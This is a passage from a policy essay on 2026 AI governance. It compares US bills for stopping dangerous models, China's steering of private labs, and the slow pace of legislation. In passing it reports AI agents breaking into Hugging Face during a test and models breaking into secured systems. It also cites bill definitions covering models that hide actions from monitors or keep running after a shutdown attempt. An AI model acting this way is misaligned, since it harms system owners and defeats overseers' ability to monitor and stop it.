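5. By day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings.
6. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it if new findings justify that. The developer can now sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days.

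The developer can propose a fix at any stage and must get an answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeys wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The order could be narrower than a shutdown, blocking only questions about biology or keeping the model available to vetted laboratories. It could also go beyond the voluntary reviews that began in June by stopping the company from using the model internally or training it further. But it would bind only the developer and those working with it, so it could not recall published weights.

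The main weakness is the limited court review in the first 45 days. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, a court could hear only a claim that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. An order as short-lived as the one on Fable might therefore never reach a judge. A developer that suspected revenge might not be able to bring such a claim, because its complaint would be about how an official had used the law. However, the secretary could not issue the same order again without materially different facts.

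The bill tries to stop officials from avoiding this procedure. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary could give a different reason, such as the danger of foreign spies using the model, as Lutnick did in June. The rule would also do little about informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

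### What the states would lose

Under the bill, states could no longer impose their own rules on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

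The June draft would have displaced state laws on how companies develop AI models for only three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The FRONTIER Act would displace a narrower set of laws with no expiry date. Its ban on state rules has no start date either, so it would presumably apply immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. They would therefore have about 18 months to do so, even if officials issued a licence on the day the rules were ready.

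### Who else could stop the model

The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. Lieu and another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, each have their own bill. These and the other main proposals differ on who may stop a model and what they need to know before doing so.

| Proposal | Who may stop a model | On what evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
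|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | The commerce secretary | A judgement that a catastrophic risk is imminent | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Nobody has to decide, because the ban is automatic | The developer has not cooperated with government testing | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
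| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The homeland security secretary | A serious incident has already happened | Introduced in the House in July |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | The NSA, through its recommendations | Tests for hacking and weapons abilities | Sent to two House committees in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Congress, in advance | The model meets the definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both houses in September |
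| Amodei's proposal | The government | Risk assessments and outside tests | No bill |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) before most of the year's incidents. It would have the Energy Department test every model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. The tests might well have revealed the imagined model's knowledge of biological weapons. But a developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release it, because the bill requires developers to take part in the tests but doesn't require their models to pass. The bill would also have the department set out options for managing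 superintelligence, and it lists nationalization as one.

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or costs $100 million, or a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The secretary could not shut down the imagined model until something went wrong. The definition also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. Lieu's bill is more favourable to developers on court review than the FRONTIER Act, however, because they could challenge a shutdown order directly in a federal appeals court.

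A bill from Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make reviews before release compulsory, whereas Executive Order 14409 only invites developers to take part. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline is a sensible protection against endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss it and let a dangerous model through. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, an objection that also applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. But his bill would not help much if someone discovered the trick after release, because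 it requires a new review only when the developer substantially changes the model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The pause would apply without evidence about any particular model, but the scope of the ban depends on how the law defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list several criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when someone tries to switch the system off. Leading models already speed up AI research and have broken into secured systems, so if meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover products already on sale. The sponsors' summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, seems to set a stricter test, describing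 systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or could dominate humans.

Dario Amodei has asked for more as the year has gone on. In June he proposed compulsory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September he asked frontier companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said Anthropic would offer them desks, badges and laptops (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He opposes a general pause, but his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

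A power over training could prevent the imagined model from being built, and would also cover models that are dangerous while still inside the company. But officials would have less evidence the earlier they acted. Under Lieu's bill they would have evidence from a real incident, under Gottheimer's a finished model to test, and under Amodei's plan perhaps only a forecast. Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it would allow time for testing without requiring proof that the new model was dangerous.

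### Whom the rules would protect

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies were trying to use regulation for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). President Trump had made almost the opposite complaint in September, when he asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

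The charge is usually that large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill concerns only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. The thresholds support his claim. A start-up that trains smaller models would pay nothing. A company that just qualifies as very large spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $30 million a year for verification would be less than 1% of its AI budget.

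Large companies could benefit in less obvious ways. Their frameworks would have to draw on widely accepted industry practices, many of which the leading labs developed themselves. The verifiers would depend on a few very rich customers. Developers would also escape stricter state laws, which helps explain why two technology trade associations supported the June draft. The consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its treatment of the states. These benefits are better grounds for suspicion than the cost of compliance. Congress could address them by letting the under secretary assign verifiers and leaving stronger state laws in place.

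Amodei's waiting period could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its design. If it applied only to the strongest model in the world, rivals could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. If every company had to wait once its models reached the same level of ability, the leaders would keep their lead.

### Pledges and lawsuits

While Congress debated, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the Accord covers much more than the systems Sanders wants to ban.

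On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The task force in the title is Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force.

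If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow up to a year after enactment. But they will hire auditors before the standards exist, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment does not face the bill's daily fines. The Accord adds no legal power to stop a model. It may make a later law easier to pass, since companies that already pay auditors have less reason to resist being required to, but it also gives Trump a reason to say that a law is unnecessary.

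Others have gone to court under existing laws. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and want a court to block further development of the most advanced models.

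California has the easier case because it can point to a real attack by one company's agents. The nonprofits are asking a judge to halt much of an industry, based partly on its leaders' warnings about the future. Neither case needs a vote in Congress, but both could take years. The FRONTIER Act would probably not end such suits if they rest on general laws, which it leaves to the states. Other bills would add grounds for suing. Crowell & Moring mention two, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

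### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and datacentres a crucial or major factor in their choice. All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Lieu plans to keep pushing for the Kill Switch Act.

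Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than it. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will be among the new members voting on it.

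In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising an older AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. The new Democratic majority may accept the duty of care and the power to block models more readily than the override of state laws.

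Any bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in early November that he did not "mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, four more than Democrats have. Trahan's changes should please Democrats, but she will find it harder to win over Republicans without Obernolte.

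## How China steers private AI laboratories

Governments do not always seize strategic technologies when they have the power to. The Chinese government can bind AI companies without a vote in the legislature, and the country's courts answer to the Communist Party, yet DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the other leading developers are still private companies. Instead of taking them over, the state decides which chatbots they may offer the Chinese public, influences which chips they buy, and increasingly controls where their staff may travel.

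### Registration before release

China's AI rules began with controlling information. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment found that this was a central goal of the country's three main measures, which covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

China's generative AI rules took effect on 15 August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it has to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice this requirement covers almost every public chatbot, and 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

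Under a standard in force since November 2025, at least 96% of a chatbot's training data must be "safe", and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of questions likely to produce forbidden answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold by the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG. Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination and calls to subvert the state. A model that is very good at writing malware could still pass these tests.

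Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write the standard. Large companies have also persuaded officials to change other draft policies, according to a lawyer who has represented Alibaba and is quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

### Chips, electricity and shares

Beijing publishes little of its guidance on chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, about two weeks after Washington let sales resume. That September the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. President Trump has since said that Beijing would not let companies buy the H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Trump is an imperfect source on Chinese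 policy, but the lack of H200 shipments is consistent with his account.

The state offsets some of the cost of using weaker chips. In 2021 China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), launched a national network to pool computing power, according to the German research institute MERICS. The network is linked to a plan to process more data in western China, where land and electricity are cheaper. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large datacentres using Chinese chips. Datacentres using Nvidia's chips did not qualify, so companies that went against the government's preference would pay more for electricity.

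Even a small shareholding can give the state influence over a company. In April 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

DeepSeek refused outside money for years. In May 2026 the state's main chip investment fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, according to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report carried by Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*. The fund had never publicly backed a developer of large language models. Rzeczpospolita's *Pekin pompuje miliardy w AI* warned that a state investor might limit how freely DeepSeek shared its work. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control in June by leading the round himself, as Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. But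 some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much influence that money bought. DeepSeek does not routinely have to disclose its investors, and some of the best public evidence on its first funding round came from a luggage maker that had to report a tiny indirect stake, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

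### Staff, foreign buyers and the Party

In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. The NDRC led a security review and had the deal reversed in April 2026. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation.

China has tightened its travel limits in steps. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). On 15 September the government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security (The New Indian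 Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organise at work, which gives the Party its own channel into them. In April 2018, after regulators closed a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. There is much less public evidence about what Party organisations do inside AI labs, so their influence on decisions about models is hard to judge.

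### Why Beijing has not seized a lab

The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering" and argues that it makes seizure mostly unnecessary. A government that can delay a company's product, chip order or foreign sale rarely needs to own the company. Seizure would also harm the labs, which depend on ambitious engineers, quick decisions and competition with one another. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials understand this risk.

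If the travel limits keep researchers in the country, Beijing has less reason to fear that a takeover would drive them abroad. But they could still join another Chinese company or work less hard. Bloomberg also reports that ambitious engineers may now emigrate earlier in their careers, so the limits may retain current researchers but lose future ones.

Open models give the Chinese state another reason not to seize the labs. The Chinese army can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without asking the company, so DeepSeek has no usage policy to defend as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved in the country's military industry. If the labs stop publishing their best models, the army will have to ask for access, and a lab could refuse.

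The essay lists five developments that could lead Beijing to take harder measures:

- An indispensable lab resists state guidance.
- A model contributes to a serious accident or political unrest.
- A war or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- An American lab makes a dangerous breakthrough while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's.
- Chinese labs come to rely on foreign computing or capital in ways Beijing cannot accept.

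The last of these has partly happened, since Chinese companies already lease much of the datacentre capacity in Johor. Even then, the essay predicts stricter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal seizure. A lab subject to all three would be private in little more than name, so the absence of a seizure is weak evidence of independence. Several labs kept publishing their best models while officials were discussing limits, which is better evidence.

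### The October 2026 rules on model weights

Until 2026 the Chinese government mostly encouraged developers to publish their weights, which has led developers abroad to build on Chinese models. Rakuten built Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's V3, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

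On 7 July Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to advanced models. Officials considered making leaks of AI technology a national security offence, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, pointed out that the government could already restrict open releases, so officials had apparently not been worried enough to do so. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June, was rated by RANE as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. Its open release counts against the prediction that officials act within months of a dangerous capability appearing, unless they did not consider this capability dangerous.

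On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft, Announcement No. 48, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. It would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any of three tests:

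- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that, but four models had more than two trillion parameters. One of them has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion for each token, as its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates. By the usual formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The parameter test therefore covers models that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss. The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft does not name a ranking.

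Training data can also bring a model under the rules. The draft bans exports of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" need a licence unless that data makes up at most 0.1% of the total (15 billion tokens in a training set of 15 trillion) and the developer meets other safety conditions.

The exemptions are generous. The Commerce Ministry, in published answers to reporters, promised automatic licences for open-source releases and exempted technology that is already public. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and paid connections to the developer's servers. This is nearly the reverse of the American approach, which restricted remote use in the Fable order but exempts open weights from review.

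Automatic licences would not help with technologies on the banned list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include AI that generates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that within a month of the draft rules, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. The draft may not be the only cause, since Alibaba had already kept a leading model closed in April, apparently for business reasons, and the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

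The licence rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but since 16 October exporters have had to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing deals, according to a state media account quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). State media had good reason to choose reassuring examples, but these examples show that registration has not stopped open releases. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow of open models. The proposed move from registration to licences supports the prediction that governments first require information and later require permission, even if permission is easy to get for now.

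### Stopping a release in China and the United States

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The Cyberspace Administration for public services at home; the Commerce Ministry for exports of weights, if the draft becomes law | The commerce secretary, by a letter under export law; officials can also ask a company to wait |
| Are the rules published? | Registration rules and draft export thresholds are; most chip guidance and the travel lists are not | Chip rules are; the framework for reviewing models is not, and the government did not publish the June letters |
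| Can a company appeal? | It can ask for reconsideration of an export licence decision or sue, but investment security decisions are final | It can sue, but the law limits court review of export decisions |

On paper, a Chinese developer planning to export a model now gets more warning than Anthropic did. The Commerce Ministry published numbers and took comments for a month, while The National Law Review notes that nothing about the June order appeared in the Federal Register. Lawyers quoted by state media said the October draft reflected several requests companies had made about an earlier version.

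American companies have more protection than Chinese ones once the government has acted. Anthropic, for example, won an injunction against the Pentagon's wider ban. A Chinese company that sued would face judges who answer to the Party, and its founders might need the government's permission to travel, so its best chance to influence a rule is before the rule is final.

### How each government reads the other

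The US and Chinese governments have responded to each other's controls before. In August 2020 Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Three weeks later, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, China added recommendation technology to its export control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok that included its algorithm.

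The Cairo Review warns that the United States and China now each mistake the other's supervision of AI companies for preparation for war. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the company's engineers working inside the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a private lab's principles limit the state. American analysts often treat Chinese labs as already nationalized. Both beliefs lead officials to expect a rival that can use all of its labs' work, which makes it harder for them to leave their own labs alone.

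China's Commerce Ministry says that the October draft targets no country and follows international practice. The draft's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is indeed the one President Biden used in 2023. But a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 welcomed the draft as leverage against American chip controls. State media say that officials began work on it in the first half of the year, so the Fable order of 12 June probably did not start the process, though it may have hurried them.

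Foreign customers give the American and Chinese governments a reason to hold back. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American power to switch off models would hurt the American companies that make them. By mid-2026 Chinese models were handling about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The National Law Review. Part of their appeal is that Washington cannot switch them off, and Beijing would weaken that appeal if it refused licences for new ones.

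## Why governments respond slowly, and when they do not

Governments took between a few hours and several years to bring the main measures in these cases into force. The time depends on when the count starts, so the table gives two starting points for each.

| Measure | Start of the count | Binding effect | Time taken | From another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Signed 1 August 1946 | 360 days | 224 days from McMahon's bill |
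| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | In force August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | 20 months from ChatGPT's release |
| US chip controls | Publication, 7 October 2022 | In stages, 7–21 October 2022 | Up to 14 days | About 4 years from the 2018 law behind them |
| Letter on Fable and Mythos | Arrival, 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 | Both models offline by midnight | Under 7 hours | 66 days from the announcement of Mythos |
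| FRONTIER Act | Introduction, 23 July 2026 | Not law on 5 December 2026 | 135 days so far | 184 days from the draft of 4 June |

The two fastest measures came from the US Commerce Department, but the comparison makes the executive branch look faster than it was. Anyone can date the start of a bill because legislators argue in public, but officials prepare export rules in private, so the count leaves out their work before publication. The department also used powers that Congress had granted in 2018, so part of the slow work was already done.

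The EU figure understates the wait, because developers' duties began a year after the law came into force, and enforcement began a year after that. The FRONTIER Act is seven weeks older if counted from the longer draft covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) than if counted from the bill covered in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

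Presidents can be slow too. In December 2025 President Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the National Law Review found the work still stalled in May 2026. Congress can pass narrow bills, such as the May 2025 law that made it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent.

### Committees and state laws

No single committee of Congress is responsible for AI, so Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into 11 bills. Besides safety, the draft covered research funding, school curricula and worker training. The House Science Committee approved the bills it received in the summer, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Democrats will control from January. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction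 After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Democrat Frank Pallone is in line to become its chairman.

In 1945 the Senate avoided this problem by creating a special committee on atomic energy, chaired by McMahon. The 1946 Act then set up a permanent joint committee of both houses. Some members of Congress want something similar for AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel because they want to protect their jurisdictions.

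The argument over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has lasted longer. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the June draft proposed a three-year ban. In November Trahan switched to "floor preemption", which would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

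Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group in that title, argues that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia's bill on AI safety plans cleared a committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

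The dispute delays other rules because the industry wants preemption in return for accepting them. Each side can also hope for better terms later. A reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) says Democrats may prefer to write a stronger bill in January rather than accept concessions now.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. The three companies' filings for the quarter add up to only $5.79 million, a difference that *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) attributes to accounting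 methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Public First, whose backers include Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million in the midterms on candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

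Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 were elected, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. It also spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost his primary for Congress even though Public First spent $15 million to help him, and other legislators may take his loss as a warning against sponsoring similar laws.

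These totals don't prove that money delayed any particular bill. Companies also lobby for laws they find acceptable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over the Illinois law. The clearest evidence of influence comes from particular decisions. Nvidia, for example, got the Gain AI Act removed from the 2025 defence bill, and David Sacks apparently needed only a phone call to stop Trump signing the May version of the order on model reviews.

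### What officials know about the models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend that much on lobbying every four months at their latest rate. A House bill would double CAISI's budget, and Obernolte thinks it will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers at a hearing that people who can do this testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

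Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

CAISI's problems are also political. In April the White House removed its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November it still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

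A shortage of experts does not always slow a government down. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral role in the June order, and nobody in the government or at the labs has a legal duty to follow its advice. The Commerce Department could act within hours partly because it did not have to wait for CAISI. Congress needs expert help more, because it has to define a dangerous model in terms that will still make sense in a few years.

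Legislators know least about models that developers have not yet released. Safety claims about AI still rest on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Security agencies learn more through the voluntary reviews, but the process is secret, so members of Congress cannot easily cite the results in public debate. CAISI's reports were one of the few sources that legislators, journalists and outside experts could all read.

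### Legal limits on speed

An agency that knows what it wants must still follow the law on making rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe the usual route for an important one:

1. The White House reviews the proposal, which can take up to 90 days.
2. The public has 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex.
3. The agency responds to the comments and writes the final version.
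4. The White House reviews the rule again, for up to another 90 days.

If each of the two reviews takes the full 90 days, the reviews and comments last between 210 and 360 days, not counting drafting. A rule that makes companies fill in standard reports also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268 days with the last review included. Some of this work can overlap with the rulemaking, but President Biden's officials still ran out of time to finish their rule on reporting large training runs.

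Agencies can skip the comment period for military and foreign affairs, or for "good cause" such as an emergency. A court accepted a good-cause claim for a 2003 rule on pilots' licences, issued more than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But another judge struck down the requirement to wear masks on public transport during the Covid pandemic, partly because officials had not justified skipping the comment period. Export controls are exempt from most of the steps in ordinary rulemaking, which helps explain why the government keeps using them on AI. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the voluntary reviews also bypass ordinary rulemaking and rest on broad executive discretion.

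An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, it must point to clear permission in a law before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject a climate rule that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

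Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models or restrict the release of weights in general. They consider the Defense Production Act a risky substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market. The government could reply that the June letter rested on export law and concerned foreign spies, a subject on which judges tend to give presidents more freedom. No court has ruled on that argument.

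Free-speech law creates different problems for different parts of an AI system. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the status of weights is unclear and would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Mark and Scher list what courts look for in such a system: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The review framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets any of these criteria.

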